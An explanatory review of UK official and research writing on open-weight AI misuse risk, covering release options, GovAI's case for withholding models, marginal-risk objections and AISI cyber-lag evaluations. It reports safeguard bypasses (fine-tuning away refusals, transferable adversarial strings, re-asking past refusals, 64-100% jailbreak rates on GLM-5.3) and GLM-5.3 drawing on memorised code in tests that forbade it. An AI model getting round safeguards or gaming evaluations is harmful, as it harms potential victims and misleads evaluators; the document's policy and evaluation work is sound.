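# UK government bodies and safety researchers on the misuse risks of open-weight AI models

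## What open weights are, and what the official documents say about them

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, which is very expensive, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at its task. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, study it or change it without having to pay for the original training. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, or not at all.

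Since 2023, a small group of UK organisations has written about the misuse risks of open-weight models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is the ministry responsible for AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced models and researches safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Outside government, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank concerned with extreme risks. GovAI staff led the work on *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argued that some future models would be too risky to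 publish, at least at first.

AISI also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence. The report grew out of the summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it.

### The range of release options

Developers can choose from seven levels of access, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out in the Report's second edition. The last column below compares each level with ordinary software. Those comparisons and the example in the bottom row come from the first edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*. In the table, an API is a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does.

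| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | Comparable software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | A hedge fund's trading algorithm |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | Google Docs |
| API access | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Squarespace |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's interface | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Salesforce's development platform |
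| Open-weight | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Microsoft Word |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Run the model and its training code, within a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Unreal Engine |
| Fully open | Use and change everything freely | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Firefox, Linux |

The first four rows are closed models, where every request passes through a system the developer controls. From the fifth row down, requests don't have to pass through such a system. The comparison with Word is a little misleading because few people could rewrite Word from the copy on their laptop, whereas fine-tuning a downloaded model is fairly cheap.

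People often call models in any of the last three rows "open source", but the label is wrong for most published models. An open source licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the licensed work for any purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models typically do not count as open source, because they come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. People still disagree about how much a developer must publish for a model to qualify. The OECD's *AI openness* attributes the problem to the term, which comes from software and fits AI poorly. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* explains that a developer can open or restrict the weights, the training data and the code each to a different degree.

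Writers in 2023 often used the term "open-source" more loosely. Seger and colleagues, for instance, applied it to any model that is free and public, whatever its licence. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters little for misuse, because the danger comes from access to the weights. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but a malicious user can ignore them. The difference matters more for the benefits, since researchers can do much more with a model when they also have its data and code.

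### Removable safeguards and permanent copies

Almost every argument about open-weight models involves the fact that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people using a model for harm. Some safeguards sit around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and account bans. These work because the developer runs the service, and someone running a private copy can leave them out. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, above all the trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can alter them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes trained refusals as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Legitimate users also alter weights, for example to adapt a model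 to a minority language, and a developer cannot easily allow this without also allowing people to remove the safeguards.

Attackers can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update between the two editions, that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But the developer of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open-weight one, can notice the attack, block the user and fix the weakness for everybody at once.

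Second, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and are easy to share. Bengio gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open models of its day, which fits on a USB stick. A developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it, and Seger and colleagues point out that malicious users have good reason not to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that halting downloads can slow the spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner.

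A business that builds on an open-weight model knows that no supplier can change or withdraw it, which the UK AI Security Institute lists as a benefit. But this permanence also makes safety depend almost entirely on the decision to release the model. A company that misjudges the risks of a closed model can tighten its safeguards later, which it can't do for copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

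### The government's papers of October 2023

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a discussion paper on "frontier AI", its name for the most capable general-purpose models, with two annexes. None of the three documents sets policy on open weights. The main paper, *Frontier AI*, states that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). The Government Office for Science drew on more than 50 experts for the first annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which is marked "Not a statement of government policy". The second, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, has no such disclaimer and draws partly on intelligence assessments.

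The main paper discusses open models in only a few paragraphs. It says that open release makes a model permanently available for others to copy and fine-tune, and that removing its safety features was already "relatively cheap". The same passage calls open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety. API access is reversible and lets the developer watch for misuse, but the paper also describes problems with it. Outsiders can use a closed model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. Alpaca's developers, for example, used responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train an open model without GPT-3.5's safety features. APIs may also require less skill and fewer resources than running a model oneself, which could make misuse easier. If a closed service's safeguards fail, an amateur may get further with it than with a powerful model they cannot install.

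In Annex A, the UK government's science office says open models pose a "qualitatively different challenge" because they widen the pool of possible misusers and greatly increase the number of people any regulation would have to reach, but a larger community can also look for their faults. A market of a few closed models offers fewer openings for misuse, but a hidden flaw in one of them could spread through everything built on it, and the companies that own them might gain too much influence over their own regulation.

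One of the annex's five scenarios for 2030 is about open models. Open-source developers of the late 2020s combine AI systems into highly autonomous agents. Accidents and cyberattacks follow, and intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are trying to develop bioweapons with the tools. Academics use the same tools to make a series of rapid discoveries. The office said its scenarios were not predictions, and it deliberately left out benign futures, so the scenario can be used to test policies but not to judge how likely these events are.

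Most of the experts the office consulted thought open models would not catch up with the leading laboratories, which had the money, data and computing power. The annex names Meta as a company that could compete and was still publishing its models. Annex B made a similar forecast, that open-source models would almost certainly improve but were "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025". On the probability scale that the UK government printed with Annex B, "highly unlikely" means a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

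As forecast, open models have not overtaken closed ones. In the 2026 edition of the Report, Bengio and colleagues still put the best closed models ahead, though by less than a year. For anyone preparing defences, the size of the gap matters more than which models lead, but the annex did not estimate it.

### The International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026

Ninety-six experts produced the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It added a section on open-weight models that was not in the interim version of May 2024. Both editions state that the Report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and the writing team say there is no single correct answer on regulating open models, and that governments will reach different conclusions depending on their priorities.

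The case for openness in that edition starts with cost. Training Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million in computing, which shuts out most companies, universities and states. Published weights let them take part anyway, adapt models to their own languages and professions, and search for faults that the developer missed. The edition also lists risks, including misuse and the spread of flaws, since a bias or weakness in a published model passes into every product built on it. It adds that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in closed ones.

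The 2025 document also discusses competition at length and calls it a key evidence gap. In the short run, open weights help small firms that could never train a model themselves. In the long run, the company that publishes the weights may gain most, because its model becomes the industry standard, outsiders improve it for free, and it can recruit from among them. The document predicts more competition among application developers but calls the effect on model developers uncertain. It also warns legislators that some rules cannot work on open models. For example, a law could require a watermark, a hidden signal that marks text or images as AI-generated, but nobody yet knows how to make one that a holder of the weights cannot remove.

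By November 2025 there was firmer evidence of one harm. In their update, Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also judged that technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models were still immature.

The February 2026 edition keeps the core of the earlier section: the scale of release options, the removable safeguards and, almost word for word, the passage on why no one can recall a model. It also still judges a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The list of benefits is largely unchanged: research, innovation, outside scrutiny, access for poorer regions and adaptation to neglected languages. A notable new benefit is that users who run a model on their own devices need not send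 sensitive data to anyone. Bengio and colleagues add that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the extra risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

The second edition also moved the section from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing them. It dropped the discussion of competition, probably because it covers only risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. The main evidence gap is now whether technical protections for open models work in the real world. The edition also reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had become important suppliers of open models, and that in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019. A new box covers the theft of weights, which would pose much the same risks as publishing them, possibly without any of the mitigations. As of December 2025, no such theft had been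 publicly confirmed.

The edition also came closer to giving advice. It states that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without ...", and that the evaluation should allow for bad actors who retrain the model. This advice is addressed to companies, and the document otherwise avoids "should" statements. It does not propose a law or name a level of risk at which a developer should withhold the weights. It also describes, as an option, staged release, in which a developer gives a model to successively larger groups and looks for problems along the way.

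### Overlapping authorship

The GovAI and government papers and the Report agree on much, partly because the same people worked on several of them.

| | GovAI paper, 2023 | Report, January 2025 | Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Seger | First author (GovAI, Cambridge) | Writer (Demos) | Writer (Demos) |
| Richard Moulange | Co-author (GovAI, Cambridge) | No listed role | Writer (CLTR) |
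| Ben Bucknall | Co-author (independent) | No listed role | Chapter lead (Oxford) |
| Ben Garfinkel | Co-author (GovAI) | Writer (Oxford) | Informal reviewer |

Bucknall also helped write the November 2025 update. Bengio sat on the expert panel that commented on the government's main discussion paper, and Anton Korinek, another co-author of the GovAI paper, advised on the government's Annex A. GovAI and CLTR reviewed drafts of the two Report editions as organisations, and AISI staff served in the secretariat.

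None of this is improper, and it would be hard to avoid in a small field. But when the same claim appears in a GovAI paper, a government annex and the International AI Safety Report, those are not three independent sources. This hardly matters for the two basic facts, which anyone who downloads a model can check. It matters more for judgements, such as how dangerous the next generation of models will be or when the risks of openness outweigh its benefits. However, Seger and colleagues warn that not every co-author endorses every claim in their paper, and Meta and Hugging Face, which have a direct interest in open models, were among the companies that reviewed both editions of the Report.

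## GovAI's case for withholding some models, and the objections

In September 2023, a month before the government's discussion papers, Seger and colleagues argued that developers should not publish the weights of some highly capable models, "at least not initially". They reasoned that some models developers will soon build could enable extreme harm, that publishing these models' weights would help attackers more than defenders, and that developers can achieve much of the benefit of openness by other means.

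This conclusion is fairly narrow. Seger and colleagues accept that openness had so far brought large net benefits in software and most AI. In a footnote, they say they are not claiming that any existing model is too risky to publish, or predicting whether the next generation will be. Elsewhere, though, they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous enough to withhold. They also expect that some models will be too risky to publish at first but become safe later, as defences improve.

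### Extreme harm, and who gains from publication

Seger and colleagues define extreme harm as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. One measure they cite is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They worry most about models that help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. In 2023 the evidence was mostly early signs. During OpenAI's pre-release testing of GPT-4, for example, one tester used the model to generate the formula of a new molecule and order the substance to their house. After biosecurity experts tested its model Claude, Anthropic judged the added danger "likely small today" but thought it could become real within two to three years.

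The paper avoids the term "frontier model" because the frontier moves, and a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still just as dangerous once a better model exists. Models that are not general-purpose can also be dangerous. Researchers had already shown that narrow AI tools from the pharmaceutical industry could help design chemical weapons, so Seger and colleagues urge similar care before publishing narrow models, though they do not otherwise analyse them.

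They give four reasons why publication would favour attackers:

- Anyone with the weights can disable the safeguards, and may be able to fine-tune the model to give it new dangerous abilities.
- Publication shows attackers weaknesses that they would have struggled to find otherwise. Researchers used the open models Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the method also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.
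- Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often partial, since nobody fully understands how these models work inside.
- Fixes don't reach every product built on a model, and even well-meaning users have a reason to refuse a safety update if it removes something the old version could do.

With ordinary software, publication usually favours defenders. Attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, so publishing the code tells them little. A patch is relatively easy to write, usually solves the whole problem, and reaches users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues take this comparison between software and AI from work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who tentatively concluded that publication would increasingly favour attackers as AI models grew more capable. Seger and colleagues also call their own conclusion tentative, because the balance between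 attackers and defenders varies with the model and its use.

These reasons are mostly about how hard it is to repair the model. But in a cyberattack, the victim's software needs repairing, and an open model might help with that. So a model could be impossible to fix and still be more useful to defenders than to attackers.

### Three benefits and their substitutes

Published weights let anyone test a model without the developer's permission. This helps most with complex safety problems, because some behaviours are discovered many months after release, and others appear only when someone changes the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire closed models, which stops other scientists from repeating earlier experiments.

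Instead of open release, Seger and colleagues propose structured access, in which a developer lets selected people use a model in specified ways without publishing its weights. For instance, an auditor might get a special interface for fine-tuning. They also consider letting vetted groups download the weights privately. They combine structured access with staged release, in which the developer offers successively larger versions through an API and watches how people misuse each one. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, the model is probably unsafe to publish, since anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards. OpenAI used a more open form of staging in 2019, when it published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months and found no evidence of misuse.

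The developer stays in charge, which is a weakness because it can pick a friendly auditor. Staged release also delays the benefits and may lose the developer customers. Weights shared privately can leak. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA were public about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers.

The argument that open release speeds progress is strongest for new applications, because people can adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Volunteers and companies built Linux this way, and it competes with Windows with far fewer resources. Safety researchers also benefit, especially those who study a model's internal workings and need almost full access to it. Seger and colleagues expect less effect on the most advanced capabilities, since few outsiders have the computing power, data or staff to advance them. They also question whether faster progress on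 those capabilities is a benefit.

Seger and colleagues' substitutes for open release include plugins that the developer reviews, downloads for vetted companies, research interfaces, and large prizes for safety breakthroughs. They call the problem with this approach "independence by permissions", in which academics can reach their own conclusions but may not know what to ask for, and the company decides what they may examine. They suggest that an independent body could allocate access, and name the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI two months later. They acknowledge that sufficiently comprehensive research interfaces did not yet exist, so developers could not yet adopt this plan in 2023.

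The third benefit is that open release spreads control of AI among more people. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that restrictions would leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. It adds that such groups could become more powerful than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who relies on it.

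Seger and colleagues agree that openness lets more people take part in developing and using AI. But they think it gives the wider public little say in how society governs AI, and that it can strengthen the original developer, as the 2025 International AI Safety Report also noted. They prefer citizens' assemblies, oversight boards that the public helps to choose, regulation by democratic governments, and taxes that share out the profits. These are the least convincing of the substitutes, because they all require companies or governments to agree to share power, while a downloaded model keeps working without their agreement.

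### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues end with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that publishing certain very capable models would be too dangerous, at least to begin with.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before deciding, including what someone could do with the model after fine-tuning it.
3. Developers should consider alternatives such as staged release, structured access and democratic oversight.
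4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree detailed standards for when to release each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licensing or fines.

They do not choose between the legal options in the last of these, and they warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

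Few developers seem to assess open models as thoroughly as the paper recommends. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices they looked for, and most met none. They proposed these practices themselves, so the review doesn't show that developers broke an agreed rule. No such rule exists, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports "no consensus about what risk management approaches are needed".

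### The objection from marginal risk

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, objected that warnings about open models lacked a point of comparison. In a December 2023 policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, they asked what marginal risk open models pose "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". An open model that explains some dangerous biology adds little risk if people can already find the same explanation with a search engine.

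Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a method with six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The GovAI paper's section on cyberattacks, for instance, did not cover how common malware attacks already were, give evidence that open models had added to them, or spell out its main assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues say a study with such gaps may still be right, but is not enough on its own to show a higher risk.

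When they applied the method, they judged the added risk low for the automated search for software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools. In their test, ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in a piece of code. They found the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images much easier to produce, many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, and people had already suffered harm. On biology, they cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet.

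The method therefore isn't just a way of excusing open models, even though some of its designers worked for companies that publish or host them, including Meta and Hugging Face. But its results date from early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected them to change as models improved. They also note that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot identify dangers that nobody has thought of.

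### How small additions compound

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats marginal risk as one way to judge a release, but says that small additions can compound over successive releases. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year is 1 per cent, and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current value. The first model raises it to 1.1 per cent, and after ten models it is about 2.6 per cent. Each release would pass a test that allowed an increase of one tenth, but together they would more than double the risk.

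This happens because each published model becomes part of the existing technology that the next developer compares against. OpenAI's tests before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 show how this could work. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, so on this test the release added little to what people could already download. But the best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Test scores don't measure risk, but a series of releases could get this close to expert level without any one of them looking like a large step.

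The risks added by successive models don't necessarily accumulate. A model no better than the last may add none, and better defences can reduce the risk between releases. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, would show any build-up. But it wouldn't settle what a developer should do once equally capable models are public, because withholding another would then prevent very little.

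### Which premises the objections touch

The marginal-risk objection mainly concerns the premise about extreme harm, but it does not refute it. Seger and colleagues were writing about future models, and thin evidence about Llama 2 is a poor guide to those. But they do not specify how capable a model must be before its developer should withhold it, which makes their premise hard to test. Much of the dispute is about who has to produce the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues want proof of significant added risk before governments consider further restrictions, while Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risk before publishing, because nobody can undo a release. The compounding reply supports the premise about extreme harm, but has no bearing on whether attackers gain more than defenders or whether the substitutes work.

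Kapoor and Narayanan instead challenge the premise about attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan call withholding "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. They think it gives at most a few months' delay, and would rather strengthen resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

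This answer is good where defenders can act quickly, but weaker for organisations that can't. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as being at real risk, and concede that the United States government, their main example, has a poor record of investing in resilience.

The arguments for openness itself, especially the one about control, challenge the premise about substitutes. Neither the marginal-risk method nor the case for resilience shows that structured access fails.

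### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position slightly. In 2024 they and their co-authors judged the added risk from automated flaw-finding to be low. In the Knight Institute essay they write that language models bring "real improvements" to flaw-finding, that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". They also say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. This is close to GovAI's case for withholding some models "at least initially". They still oppose licensing, which the 2023 paper lists as an option, and they challenge supporters of such measures to say exactly how far they would go.

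Elizabeth Seger's public work now puts more weight on the benefits of openness. She is a former GovAI research scholar, now an affiliate there and Director of Digital Policy at Demos, a UK think tank, according to her GovAI profile. Demos and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published *Open Horizons*, based on a June 2024 workshop that OpenMined describes as seeking the benefits of openness "while managing risks". In July 2025 Demos published *The Open Dividend*. According to the summary in Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025), it argues that the UK cannot outspend the United States or China, so it should make models, data, computing power and safety tools more openly accessible. The summary discusses the danger of leaving AI to a few firms, but not misuse. None of this contradicts the 2023 paper, which objected only to publishing some highly capable models. GovAI appears not to have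 published a follow-up.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes the argument for withholding further. It recommends that developers open a model only once they have credible evidence of its safety, which puts the burden of proof on them more firmly than the GovAI paper did.

Nvidia's 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need advanced models when attackers have them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar argument in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company had used the model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls the argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in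 a week, faster than a hospital can.

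## How far open models lag, and whether their safeguards survive

The sooner anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one, the faster hospitals and other defenders must act. Researchers measure this capability lag by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a given open one, then counting the months between the two releases. During the lag, defenders who can use the closed model have a chance to repair weaknesses before attackers can run something as good without safeguards.

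The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group Epoch AI have each measured how far open models lag in cyberattacks. Epoch AI's result appears in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used data from Artificial Analysis and METR, two outside groups that test AI models.

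| Source | Open model | What the test covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, with Artificial Analysis data | Best of 2025 | Maths, coding, languages and reasoning | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, with METR data | Best of 2025 | Length of task a model can finish | 8 at most |
| UK AI Security Institute | Releases of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
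| UK AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

All of these figures fit the 2026 International AI Safety Report's estimate of "less than one year", but a hospital with ten months to replace old software is in a much better position than one with four.

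### AISI's cyber study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually need more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. AISI left out 26 of its tasks to include older models in the comparison. When it ran the full set with twenty times as many tokens, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

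The other test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber tasks.

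AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Still, the *Trends Report* had found a similar pattern in general ability, with a lag of four months on standard benchmarks and up to eight months on long tasks. AISI suggested in the report that trailing developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or that open models may be worse at long tasks. The shorter lag probably matters more for a skilled attacker who wants help with single steps, and the longer one for an attacker who wants the model to do everything.

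The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts might make up for a lower success rate, but not for a step the model can't do at all.

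AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns that the results cover only cyber and can't be extended to other abilities, such as biology. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because this affects open and closed models alike, it distorts the measured lag less than it distorts estimates of how dangerous the models would be against a well-defended network.

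The evidence that the lag is shrinking is fairly weak. AISI's 2026 range is based on two open models, and Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 falls within the 2025 range. The *Trends Report* found that the general gap narrowed in the 18 months to January 2025, but that the trend since then depends on the test.

How much weaker an open model is also depends on the pace of progress, not just on its lag in months. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months or faster. With a doubling time of eight months, a model four months behind could complete tasks about 70 per cent as long as the leader's, or half as long if the doubling time fell to four months.

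### Mythos Preview and the open models that followed

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

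Counting from April, AISI's lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. The 2025 lag of six to ten months would put it between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI did not make this forecast, and it cautioned that its results, which cover closed models up to February 2026, do not predict whether open models will repeat the later jumps.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. The best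 closed models completed it in six or seven runs out of ten.

The joint team also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate a lag from these results. They called the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run.

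Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the weights came out later that month. The release came between four and five months after Mythos Preview, near the early end of the range.

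People disagree about whether GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, is more cautious. Epoch AI's finding that open models lag by six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in finding Z.ai's model dangerous. But Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results could both be right if GLM-5.3 is strongest at building complete attacks on software, which Anthropic tested, and weaker at other cyber work.

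The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. It kept reproducing memorised code in tests that forbade this. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily bias estimates of the lag in one direction. But it makes scores on published flaws hard to interpret, including GLM-5.3's 84.5 per cent on one such benchmark, where it beat Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.

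AISI does not appear to have published a new estimate of the lag since July, but it has shown that the best closed models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. So even if GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview, it may still be well behind the best closed models. AISI expects to test other laboratories' models in future.

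### Safeguards in current open models

The lag would matter less if safeguards kept working after release, but those in recent open models barely slowed testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the UK AI Security Institute got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, even without any changes to the weights Z.ai had published. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple methods, all of which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3's safeguards were this weak despite two extra weeks of work on the controls and a form of staged release, in which Z.ai gave selected security partners access first.

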